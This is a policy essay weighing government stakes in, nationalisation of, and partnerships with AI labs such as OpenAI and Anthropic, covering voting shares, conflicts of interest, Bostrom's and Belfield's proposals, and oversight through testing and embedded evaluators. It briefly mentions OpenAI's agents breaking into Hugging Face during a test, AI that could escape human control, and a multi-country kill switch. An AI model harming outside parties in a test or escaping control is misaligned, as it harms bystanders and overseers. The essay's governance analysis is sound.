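OpenAI itself proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026. On 5 June, Trump said that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the public partners in "this revolution", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. The next day, Chen (2026) wrote in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* that nobody had settled the details of an OpenAI deal. TAG24, citing Semafor, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares to seed savings accounts for American children,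 while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

By 2 July the press was reporting that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, noted that such a stake raised questions about regulatory conflicts. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a government-run fund, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*. A source told Reuters that month that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration.

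The talks have not led to an announced stake in OpenAI or Anthropic. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that when TIME asked Trump in October about investing in the two companies, he said "I might". Namrata Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia* reports that he ruled out nationalising the leading labs. In late November he was considering a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia but had not raised it with the company.

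Trump's model is Intel. In August 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker and took no seat on its board. Days earlier, Trump had called for the chief executive to resign. He then suggested the stake to the chief executive, who Trump says agreed. By Trump's own estimate, the government has now gained $60 billion to $70 billion. Even a much smaller gain would make the idea attractive to a president.

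Intel is the largest of many such deals. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counts government stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier administrations usually bought shares during wars or crises and with Congress's approval, as in the bank rescues of 2008. Tad DeHaven, an analyst at Cato, says this administration has acquired its stakes without legislation.

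The way a government gets its shares matters as much as the percentage. The US government bought its Intel shares, OpenAI reportedly discussed giving it shares for free, and the senator would take shares as a tax. If the government bought 5% of Anthropic at the market price, taxpayers would first have to provide $75 billion, and they would gain only if the shares returned more than other uses of the money.

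### What a stake would be worth, and what it would control

The figures below are based on a $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic and a US population of about 340 million. The last column assumes that the government holds ordinary Class A shares, the kind the public can buy.

| Stake | Value | Value per US resident | Yearly payment per resident at 5% | Share of general votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
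| 5% (the OpenAI idea) | $75 billion | about $220 | about $11 | about 2.5% |
| 10% (roughly the Intel deal) | $150 billion | about $440 | about $22 | about 5% |
| 50% (the Sanders bill's share) | $750 billion | about $2,200 | about $110 | about 25% |

A 5% stake in one company would therefore pay each American about the price of a sandwich a year. Even the income from half of Anthropic would not replace anyone's wages. The senator's figure of $1,000 a year assumes a tax on the whole AI industry, and supporters of the smaller stakes have to hope that the companies become worth many times what they are now.

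The stake carries about half the votes its size would suggest, because Anthropic's preliminary prospectus of October 2026 reserves 50.1% of votes for the founders' Class F share. A holder of 5% of Class A gets 5% of the remaining 49.9%, or about 2.5% of the total. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder will have 3.2% of Class A and 1.6% of the total vote, which matches this calculation. The government's voting figures would be slightly higher in practice, because Amazon, Google and other partners hold shares that do not normally vote.

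Buying newly issued shares would not let the government outvote the founders, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains, because the voting weight of the Class F share adjusts to stay at 50.1%. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote it. If they cannot form a majority, its votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, which would roughly double the government's influence on those questions. The Class F share also ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days and a further 450 days then pass. A public fund might eventually gain real power this way, but it could take decades.

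Senator Sanders's bill would affect the same company differently, because it takes half of each class of shares. Whatever its charter says, Anthropic would have to give the fund a second Class F share and a second Class T share, the kind the Long-Term Benefit Trust uses to elect most of the board. The commission would then have exactly 50% of the votes on every question, however much weight each class carries. It could block any proposal that needed a majority but could pass nothing without at least one other shareholder. The commission and the trust would each have one Class T share when electing the directors the trust now picks, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie.

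This assumes that the two Class F shares would divide the 50.1% equally, which seems the natural reading because the prospectus gives that figure to the class as a whole. If so, the bill would give the public a veto over Anthropic's shareholders, while an Intel-style deal would give it an investment.

OpenAI's idea is similar to the Intel deal, because the OpenAI Foundation would appoint the whole board even if the government held 5% of the shares.

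### When the owner is also the regulator

DeHaven objects to government stakes mainly because they give the referee "a personal stake in the teams". A government that owned part of OpenAI would still license its exports, buy its products and investigate its accidents. It would also know about its own decisions before the market did. Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal trouble, including accusations of insider trading.

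Schneier and Nathan Sanders made a fuller version of the objection in June 2026, two months before they called for nationalisation after a crash. They share the senator's goals and do not oppose his fund outright, but they expect it to work against those goals. A government that owned half of the AI industry would profit from weak regulation, fewer competitors and careless adoption. If a $5 trillion rise in Nvidia's value would double part of the fund, its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Schneier and Sanders suspect this is why AI billionaires are so open to the idea.

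Their evidence is Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They argue that the fund has not made those companies greener and that the money has made Norway slower to act on the climate. The example is weaker than it looks because the fund limits itself to 10% of any company, as TAG24 points out, so it has never had the votes to impose a policy. The fund also invests only abroad, whereas Norway depends on oil mainly because it taxes production at home and owns a large part of it directly.

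That last point also counts against their own alternative. They would rather tax the companies, for example through Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on data centres' energy use, and pursue control by other means. But a Treasury that relied on the levy would also want more data centres. One clear advantage of a tax over a stake in a single company is that it gives the government no reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic. Altman's suggestion of equal stakes would also remove much of that favouritism.

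The US government can acquire a conflict of interest without owning a stake in a company. Since January 2026 it has required a share of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China, which it must also approve on security grounds. It owns no stake in Nvidia, but it now makes money when it approves these sales.

The bill addresses part of the objection. Its commissioners could not hold shares in AI companies or work for one within five years of leaving, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. The fund could not bail out a failing company. Most importantly, its directors would have a legal duty to consider safety as well as money.

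The bill cannot remove voters' financial interest in AI companies, because every American would receive a payment tied to the value of AI shares. If the commission blocked a dangerous model and the fund lost a tenth of its value, a $1,000 payment would fall by about $100, and people would know to blame the commission. Alaska, which the bill cites as a model, shows how visible such changes are. Its oil dividend fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. The commissioners would not be elected, but the politicians who draw up the lists of candidates for their seats would still have to face voters.

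Reason (2026) objects from the opposite direction, arguing that the bill seizes property and then adds a new regulatory regime. The point about regulation seems right, because directors with a duty to pursue public goals would regulate each company from inside, case by case, without the general rules that let a company know in advance what it may do.

Full public ownership of the kind Schneier and Sanders proposed in August would solve one of these problems, since an agency has no share price to protect. But the government would then be judging the safety of its own models.

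### Founding a public laboratory instead

In June, Schneier and Sanders preferred what they call a public option, in which a state or federal institution would build and run its own models. Private companies would have to match or beat those models to win customers, and the government would have no shares in those companies to protect.

Schneier and Sanders give the example of Apertus, a language model built by public servants and university researchers in Switzerland. Its developers trained it on appropriately licensed data, using an existing public supercomputer that runs on renewable energy. Schneier and Sanders say it far outdoes OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European rules, including copyright, but concede that it does not seriously compete with them on performance. Spain and Singapore also have public AI labs, and Germany and Australia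 let the public run models on national supercomputers.

A model like Apertus could suit a school or government office that cares more about where its training data came from than about using the best system. It puts much less competitive pressure on a company whose customers pay for the best system.

Competing at the frontier would cost far more. Schneier and Sanders put the whole federal research budget at $200 billion. Anthropic alone has $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within twelve months, so a public laboratory that tried to match it could use about a third of that budget.

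## The case for keeping the companies private

Much of the case against public ownership comes from American free-market think tanks. Writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, Adam Thierer argued that outright ownership, minority stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" all make the same mistake of treating AI as too important to leave to competitive markets.

### Competition, politics and speech

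Thierer argues that nobody can know in advance which designs, products and firms will turn out best. People find out by trying things, and in a competitive market the failures lose money and are replaced. Thierer calls this a discovery process. He points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI firms. If officials owned the companies, they would have to decide which firms and technical approaches to support, and he expects them to protect what already exists.

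Thierer's argument fits the growth of the American internet industry well, but frontier AI is harder to enter. Anthropic's computing commitments alone run to hundreds of billions of dollars, and few newcomers could raise a tenth of that. Competition among a handful of rivals still weeds out bad ideas, though they are far fewer than the "thousands of entrepreneurs" he has in mind.

He also worries that companies would compete for official favour instead of customers. He relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry gradually comes to identify the public interest with that of the companies it regulates. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and prices. Kahn concluded that the board served the airlines so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help passengers, and he worked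 with Congress to do so.

AI models answer questions and write text, so Thierer treats state ownership as a threat to free expression too. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war and their late-night hosts' remarks about Trump. The administration has also used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer expects officials with similar power over an AI company to pressure it over its models' answers.

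However, the airlines and broadcasters in these examples were private companies. Kahn's board and Carr's threats are therefore evidence against giving officials wide discretion over companies, whether or not the government owns them. Only the US Steel case concerns ownership, and there the government held a golden share, which let it veto particular decisions. An ordinary 5% holding would not carry those vetoes.

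Thierer would rather address the concerns behind nationalisation through broad taxes and generally applicable regulation. A tax on profits would give the public some of the money from AI, and a rule that binds every developer is harder to use against one the president dislikes. He does not say which taxes or rules he would accept. This omission matters most for safety, because he counts licensing, extensive reviews and compliance mandates among the harms of nationalisation. A law requiring every developer to pass a safety test before releasing a model would be generally applicable, but it would also be the kind of review he warns against.

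### Whether a small stake stays small

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, objects specifically to government shareholdings. In *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, it argues that "government participation in profits inevitably becomes government participation in direction". It says Washington is becoming the companies' military partner, subsidiser, regulator and customer all at once, and that if it becomes a shareholder as well, nobody will be able to tell which of the companies' decisions are still private. The institute is also troubled that the companies are helping to design this arrangement, and cites an OpenAI blueprint that promotes public wealth funds, wage supports and portable benefits.

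"Inevitably" is too strong, since a 5% stake in Anthropic would carry too few votes to decide anything. But the institute's argument does not depend on votes. A company that sells to the Pentagon, needs export licences and has the Treasury as a shareholder has several reasons to do what the White House asks. It is hard to show that the shares add much to the other reasons, since Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign before the government had bought any Intel stock.

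Mike Masnick takes this point further in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). He describes the 5% stake that OpenAI offered, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, as "Donald Trump demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". Press reports said that OpenAI hoped to defuse political pressure, which fits Masnick's reading but doesn't prove there was a threat. If he is right, the government had leverage over the company before it had any shares, and a company that refused to hand over a stake would still be subject to that leverage.

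### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned about the dangers of advanced AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defends private ownership on different grounds. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies should develop AGI and that people all over the world should be able to own them. His model has five features:

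- **Wide international shareholding:** Individuals, investment funds and governments in any country can buy shares.
- **Protection against expropriation:** Laws, public pledges and the location of assets make it difficult for a government to seize the company.
- **Stronger corporate governance:** The board might meet more often than usual, for example, and have its own resources for internal oversight.
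- **A government framework:** The host government sets rules for responsible development, and may form a partnership with the company.
- **International agreements:** Countries add these as far as they want them and can reach them.

Bostrom says present arrangements already come fairly close to this, which he takes as a reason to resist nationalisation. Anthropic and SpaceX have both listed on the stock market since he wrote, which brings the arrangements closer still.

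His main example is a single American company, AGI Corp, that leads the development of AGI. Anyone in the world can buy its Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes and Class C shares a thousand. The company might sell these only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and it might give Class C to its founders. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, can also buy shares, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country.

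The US government helps AGI Corp get far ahead. It might subsidise the company, restrict competitors' access to advanced chips, and waive antitrust law so that AGI Corp can buy those competitors. The company remains subject to American law, so the government can block an unsafe product, vet technical staff, or halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards. But the government promises not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it, or force foreigners to sell their shares.

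Thierer would presumably dislike AGI Corp as much as nationalisation, since it is a monopoly that depends on government favour. Bostrom does not choose between AGI Corp and a version with several competing companies, in which the government would neither give one company special help nor suppress its rivals. He thinks the choice depends on what AGI is like. If it resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If it could escape human control, the leading developer may need to pause without losing the race to a less careful competitor.

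Bostrom also has less faith than Thierer in general rules, because if AI improves very quickly, officials will not have time to write regulations and someone will have to use judgement. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, government representatives inside the company, or an oversight board. His model of private ownership therefore allows a lot of state involvement, even government share purchases, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute would not accept.

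### Why foreign owners might deter a seizure

Bostrom expects governments to be more tempted to seize an AGI company than a defence contractor. Defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. An AGI company might earn enormous profits, employ few people for its size and be blamed for widespread job losses. He thinks such a company needs support from many powerful people who would lose money if the government seized it.

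Foreign shareholders are meant to add to this protection. A rival country that owns shares benefits when the company succeeds, so it has less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), Bostrom suggested that Chinese investors could buy shares in American AI firms, and American investors in Chinese ones. The company could also keep data centres and model weights in several countries, so that a seizure at home would not capture everything. Bostrom imagines a switch that several countries control jointly. Each country would regularly send a coded signal to the company's data centres, including those in the United States, and the machines would stop if too few signals arrived.

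He compares this with multinationals that bring in prominent local business families as co-investors before building expensive infrastructure in a country with uncertain rule of law. The comparison supports only part of his argument. Local families can deter their own government because they have influence over it, and in the United States American shareholders would play that role. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, and a politician who wanted to seize a company in which China held 20% might cite the Chinese stake as a reason to do so. The switch could also backfire, because a government that knew foreign powers could turn off its most important data centres would have a strong security reason to take them over.

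In the August 2025 version of the paper, Bostrom adds that the US Constitution's rule on just compensation protects foreign shareholders as well as Americans, and that foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. A treaty gives other countries less protection, because Congress can override it with a later statute. Less formal promises are weaker still. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and the British had to develop their own bomb at great expense.

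This is one of his reasons for preferring shares in a company to an international project modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory run jointly by a group of mainly European governments. He also thinks such a project would be slow to negotiate and might struggle to keep secrets with staff from all over the world. He concedes that other governments might see it as more legitimate than an American corporation, and might prefer a project whose profits the United States did not tax.

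The Constitution entitles owners to a fair price if the government takes their company, but it doesn't entitle them to keep it, so foreign shareholders would lose their say in how it is run. Bostrom himself notes that the United States has frozen or seized foreigners' assets in national security crises, and a takeover would be most likely in such a crisis.

### Who would share in the gains

Bostrom argues that nationalisation may be less equal than private ownership on a world scale, even though it sounds more equal. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is calculated by ranking the world's population from the smallest holding to the largest and plotting the cumulative share of the total. If B is the area under this curve, the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B.

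Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's people. If they shared a national project equally and nobody else had a share, the Lorenz curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of the population and then rise in a straight line to 1. The area under the curve, B, would be a triangle with base 0.042 and height 1, which is 0.021. The Gini coefficient, 1 − 2B, would be about 0.96.

For the private model, Bostrom starts from the Gini coefficient for global wealth, which is about 0.89. Standard databases do not directly measure the coefficient for stocks. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 because rich people own a larger share of stocks than of wealth in general. On these figures, private ownership is slightly more equal than nationalisation. He adds that governments would tax the companies and their shareholders and spend the money on many more people, which would increase this advantage.

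One weakness of the comparison is its assumption that AGI Corp's shares would be spread as widely as all the world's stocks taken together, but a young company's founders usually own a lot of it. Anthropic's founders, for example, together hold about 22% of its Class A shares. If the rest of Class A followed the worldwide pattern, the Gini coefficient for Class A would be between 0.92 and 0.94.

Bostrom applies his figures to influence as well as money, and founder shares affect influence much more. If 1% of AGI Corp's shares were Class C and the rest were Class A, the Class C holders would have 1,000 votes for every 99 held by everyone else, or about 91% of the total. At Anthropic, the founders' Class F and Class A shares together carry about 61% of the vote. The table shows the resulting Gini coefficients if the remaining shares follow the worldwide pattern. For the US project, the last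 column assumes that every American has an equal say.

| Arrangement | Gini for money | Gini for votes |
|---|---|---|
| US project, nothing shared abroad | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| US project, 5% of gains shared equally abroad | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Company with one vote per share | 0.90–0.92 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Anthropic, counting Class A and Class F | 0.92–0.94 | 0.96–0.97 |
| AGI Corp, with 1% of shares in Class C and a few founders holding them | 0.90–0.92 | 0.99 |

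Voting power is therefore at least as unequal in Anthropic as in the US project, and could be more unequal in AGI Corp. These figures understate the founders' power, because a group with more than half of the votes wins whenever its members agree. Bostrom says that voting rights should ideally be widely distributed too, but his model does not require it. He also points to other kinds of influence, such as foreign governments' ability to regulate AI products in their own countries, or to seize data centres there if the US government breaks its promises.

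The result for money is also sensitive to small amounts of sharing. If a US project gave a fraction *s* of its gains to people abroad, in equal amounts, the Gini coefficient would fall to 0.958 − *s*. Sharing about 4% would match the upper end of Bostrom's estimate for stocks, and about 6% would match the lower end. At 5%, each American would still receive more than 400 times as much as each foreigner, so the Gini coefficient is a crude guide to fairness when inequality is this high.

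Bostrom's legal argument is a good reply. Congress could break a promise to share 5% of the gains abroad, as it broke the promise to Britain in 1946, whereas a foreign shareholder could go to court. The equality case for private ownership therefore depends less on the Gini figures than on how far foreigners can trust the US government to keep paying them.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Most people whom a dangerous model could harm own no shares in the company that builds it, so they would bear the risk while the owners took most of the gains. This is the hardest objection for defenders of private ownership to answer. After Bostrom's paper appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one reader told him that most people "do not consent to the risks" of superintelligence. The reader would refuse to gamble with everyone's lives even at odds of 99 to 1. The attack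 on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small example of this problem, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test but suffered the break-in.

Another reader, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for making the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that governments should not retroactively confiscate the gains of people who followed the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100%.

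Thierer's essay does not discuss human extinction, but his principles suggest that general laws can protect bystanders from AI without the state owning anything. A government laboratory would expose the same bystanders to similar experiments, and officials could turn the results against citizens. This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents but less so for a disaster that nobody survives, because competition reveals mistakes only after people make them. One of Bostrom's readers suggested that courts could impose huge damages after a near miss, and that companies could be required to insure themselves against damages they could not pay. That would make carelessness expensive, but only if a near miss came before the disaster.

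Bostrom responds to worries about dangerous models by noting that his approach has two potential vetoes, while a government-run project has only one. The company can decide not to build or release a model it considers too risky, and the host government can forbid it. The extra veto helps when either the company or the government is cautious, but not when both want to beat China. He also accepts that his proposal would presumably not suit anyone who wants to stop AGI altogether, because it is a plan for developing AGI.

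Bostrom has since defended taking the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have dangerous surgery, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-behaved superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine permanently gave them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live for about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

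The result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to about 33%. In Bostrom's more detailed models, which account for safety research and people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, the best choice is often to pause for months or a few years once AGI is available. All the models include only people alive now. Bostrom told Gulan Media that someone who valued future generations equally might favour a somewhat more patient approach. The Swedish statistician Olle Haggstrom calls the paper's support for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

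Even if the life-expectancy arithmetic is right, it does not resolve the complaint about consent. A surgeon normally asks the patient first, but superintelligence would affect billions of people who would disagree about when it should arrive. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor should want it sooner than people who are young and comfortable. An average gain in life expectancy does not determine who may decide for all of them, and it gives shareholders no special authority to do so.

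Nationalisation would not supply the missing consent either, because 95.8% of the world's people would have no vote in a US project. The objection does support giving a public authority the power to stop a dangerous model, whoever owns the company. That power would have to cover training and internal tests, since OpenAI's agents did their damage before any release. Bostrom's model already includes this power. Thierer would find it harder to accept, because he does not want officials to have the kind of discretion needed to stop one company's model.

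## The case for close partnership

In early March 2026, Sam Altman took questions on X about OpenAI's agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. He said AGI might be better as a government project, but that this looked unlikely. But he thought a close partnership between governments and the companies was "super important" (Cassel, *Sam Altman wonders*).

Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported that Altman was "terrified" of AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government". But he also called the government's dispute with Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". The Pentagon had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Altman said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse this "very bad decision" (Fortune, 2026).

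Partnership appeals to someone with both worries, because government gets a say and the companies keep their independence. It also suited OpenAI, which had won classified work while the government was pushing a rival away. OpenAI's interest doesn't make Altman wrong, but his posts contain little argument, and others have made the case in more detail.

### Why each side needs the other

The government has intelligence about foreign spies, the power to grant security clearances, and legal authority to stop dangerous activities. The companies have the researchers, the capital and the computers. If a foreign service tries to steal a model, the government and the lab each have only part of what they need to stop the theft. An intelligence agency may know who is behind the attempt but cannot see the lab's network. The lab's engineers can see a strange login but don't know whose it is, and they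 cannot read the agency's warning without clearances.

Neither the state nor a company can get everything it needs from the other by force. A company cannot make the state share its secrets. The state can order a company to hand over a model, but it cannot force researchers to come up with ideas for the next one, and those who resent the order can resign.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that the US government would want companies' active and willing participation, and that the best way to get it is to let them profit. Buying the companies would cost trillions, and taking them without payment would meet fierce legal and political opposition. The government has also had little practice running large state projects in recent decades. Willing partners are less likely to tie the project up in lawsuits.

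He sees the Defense Production Act as a limited tool because it gives officials little power to direct how a company works. Hastings-Woodhouse thought the act might be strong enough to end private frontier training. Both could be right, because an order could take a lab's chips without making its staff design a better model for the government.

AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, so if a company could not profit from its models, its executives and researchers would lose money too. Belfield adds that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. A government that stopped them profiting from AI could damage the whole stock market, and he doubts that any administration would want to do that.

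Willing participation, however, is a better way to get models built than to get them protected, as Belfield's own discussion of security shows. To reach the top two of RAND's five security levels, a lab might have to put its researchers in small windowless rooms, ban personal devices and give up tools such as Slack and Zoom. Staff might have to disclose their finances and drug habits and get approval before attending a conference abroad. A company that did all this alone would probably lose people to its competitors. It might also break the law, because American employers may not discriminate against non-citizens unless the government requires it. Belfield concludes that companies are unlikely to go this far unless the government both requires and helps all of them to do it.

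### Bringing in allied countries

Belfield wants the partnership to include American allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. His model is the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35 fighter. Lockheed Martin leads the work, and allied governments share the cost in three tiers. Countries that contribute more get more of the technology and earlier access to the aircraft. He admits the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

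One of his reasons is cost. In September 2024 he expected a leading computing cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, which he thought would be one of the largest investments any company had ever made. Allied governments could share the debt. Private investors have since proved willing to provide the money, as Anthropic's computing commitments show, which weakens this reason but strengthens his case for including companies.

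His point about resources has held up better. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves. Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. If the United States shut its allies out, they could withhold these resources or pool them in a rival project. When Belfield wrote, the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. He thinks a rival project would be very much a second choice for the allies, since those in East Asia rely on the United States to defend them against China. Even so, their refusal to cooperate would slow an American project.

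Belfield also thinks involving allies would make the project more responsible. Allied governments and investors would ask for evidence before funding it, so a single leader would find it harder to make a reckless decision in secret. A foreign rival would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because Washington would first have to persuade its partners.

These benefits depend on how much influence the allies have. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and only notify or consult the others, who could object or withdraw. The computers would be in the United States, and American agencies would be in charge of their security. An ally that withdrew could not take its share of the machines, although the Netherlands or Taiwan could hold back future supplies. A country that contributed only money would have much less leverage, as Britain learned when Congress ended atomic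 cooperation in 1946.

Belfield ranks an allied project against a purely private one and a national one. In the table, 1 is best and 3 is worst.

| Property | What Belfield means by it | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Thieves cannot take the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys a system before rigorous tests show it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
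| Non-adversarial | No race tempts developers to cut corners | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | The project does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | Those who run the system cannot easily turn it against people's rights | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | The project has a reasonable chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show how far apart the options are. If all seven properties counted equally, the allied project would come first with the lowest rank total, 10, and the private and national projects would tie at 16. But the allied project ranks last on feasibility, and its advantages on other properties matter only if governments agree to it.

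Belfield ranks the national project worst for misuse, whereas Barnett and Scher gave their US National Project a low misuse risk. Barnett and Scher were mainly worried about dangerous models reaching terrorists. Belfield means abuse by the people who control the system, including attempts to weaken democracy. A guarded national project could easily be good at keeping models from terrorists but bad at preventing abuse by the people who control it.

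The table also leaves out a partnership between the US government and American companies alone, which is what most people in the 2026 debate have in mind. Several of the allied project's high ranks come from involving more than one government, so they are evidence for including allies but much weaker evidence that a domestic partnership would be better than either private development or a national project.

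### Five designs

People use "partnership" for arrangements that give government very different amounts of control. The table compares five of them.

| Design | What government gets | What government gives | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractor | Models for military and intelligence work, on agreed terms | Contracts and access to classified networks | The company decides on public release; the contract governs official use |
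| Pre-release testing | Early access, and warning of dangerous abilities | Test results, and reassurance for customers | The company, unless a law lets officials block a release |
| Government-supplied security | Models that are harder to steal, and possibly a view of internal systems | Classified warnings, staff vetting, money and perhaps energy | The company |
| Embedded evaluators | Reports from inside the company, if the evaluators may share them | Little so far; legal powers for the evaluators, if it copies bank supervision | The company, unless a supervisor can intervene |
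| Joint venture | First access and the main say | Land, permits, energy, security and a share of the funding | The government, after consulting its partners |

Under the contractor design, the government and the company argue mainly about how the government may use a model after acquiring it. telecomlive.in's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sparks debate* reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon includes safeguards against domestic mass surveillance. Altman promised that OpenAI would not take part in such surveillance even if Congress made it legal, because he thinks it violates the Constitution. A contract can include that promise, but a company may struggle to check what officials do with its model on a classified network. The contract also gives the government no say over what the company sells to other customers.

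Pre-release testing addresses public release directly. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to new models before and after release. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The testers could report a problem but could not stop a release. Belfield would eventually let regulators block a release, or require further tests, safeguards or training before approving a model. That would turn testing into a licensing system, and companies that now take part voluntarily might object.

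Testing has technical limits too. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said that evaluators can often learn little from test results about how a model will behave outside the test. Tests run shortly before a public release would also come too late to prevent an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

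Government-supplied security could help with this if officials asked for information in return. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that a company tell the government about the systems it uses internally in exchange for energy and better protection. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and might gain work from closer scrutiny. The exchange still makes sense because each side would get something it cannot easily get elsewhere.

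Only a state can provide some kinds of protection. A company can improve its own security, but it cannot threaten another country with sanctions. When Gekker and colleagues asked specialists to rank priorities for AI security, they ranked a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important. Better sharing of information about threats and incidents came second, and joint public and private investment in security came sixth.

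Embedded evaluators would examine how a company works as well as its finished models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in September 2026 as part of a plan to slow how fast AI improves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that commercial competition makes AI's risks worse and that safety work needs time to catch up. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, the evaluators would have ongoing access much like an employee's. They would report incidents, help assess the training process, and check whether the company follows its stated safety practices.

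Bank supervision offers a model for this. American supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks year-round. The examiners work for the state and can demand documents, and their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice. Fees from banks fund much of this work, but a bank cannot dismiss an examiner whose findings it dislikes. The evaluators now preparing to enter AI companies mostly come from small nonprofits that have none of these powers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that nobody had settled who would pay them, what they could see or whom they would report to. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a law requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Such a law would ensure that each developer had an evaluator, but the evaluator would still need protection against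 being replaced by a friendlier one.

A joint venture would give government the most control. In Belfield's version, the partners start with a pilot in which they agree to buy the next generation of chips in advance, build a cluster and train one frontier model under strict security. If the pilot goes well, they build a larger cluster for the next generation. The partners could run the model centrally and let users in member countries reach it over the internet. They could also send copies of the weights to licensed organisations in each country, which he compares to an enrichment plant supplying fuel to nuclear power stations. The copies would be convenient but would need monitoring, since each one is another target for thieves.

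### Whether companies would capture the state

Critics on the left fear that partnership will lead officials to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee. Glickman, Kak and Myers West (2026) argue in *The Great AI Grift* that the government gives the industry a great deal and asks for little in return. Kak and Myers West lead AI Now, a research institute critical of the large AI companies. The paper's examples include a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres, and a programme that offers companies the Department of Energy's genomic and other data to develop commercial products. According to the paper, David Sacks, who then led the administration's AI policy, also kept stakes in nearly 450 companies that his policies would help.

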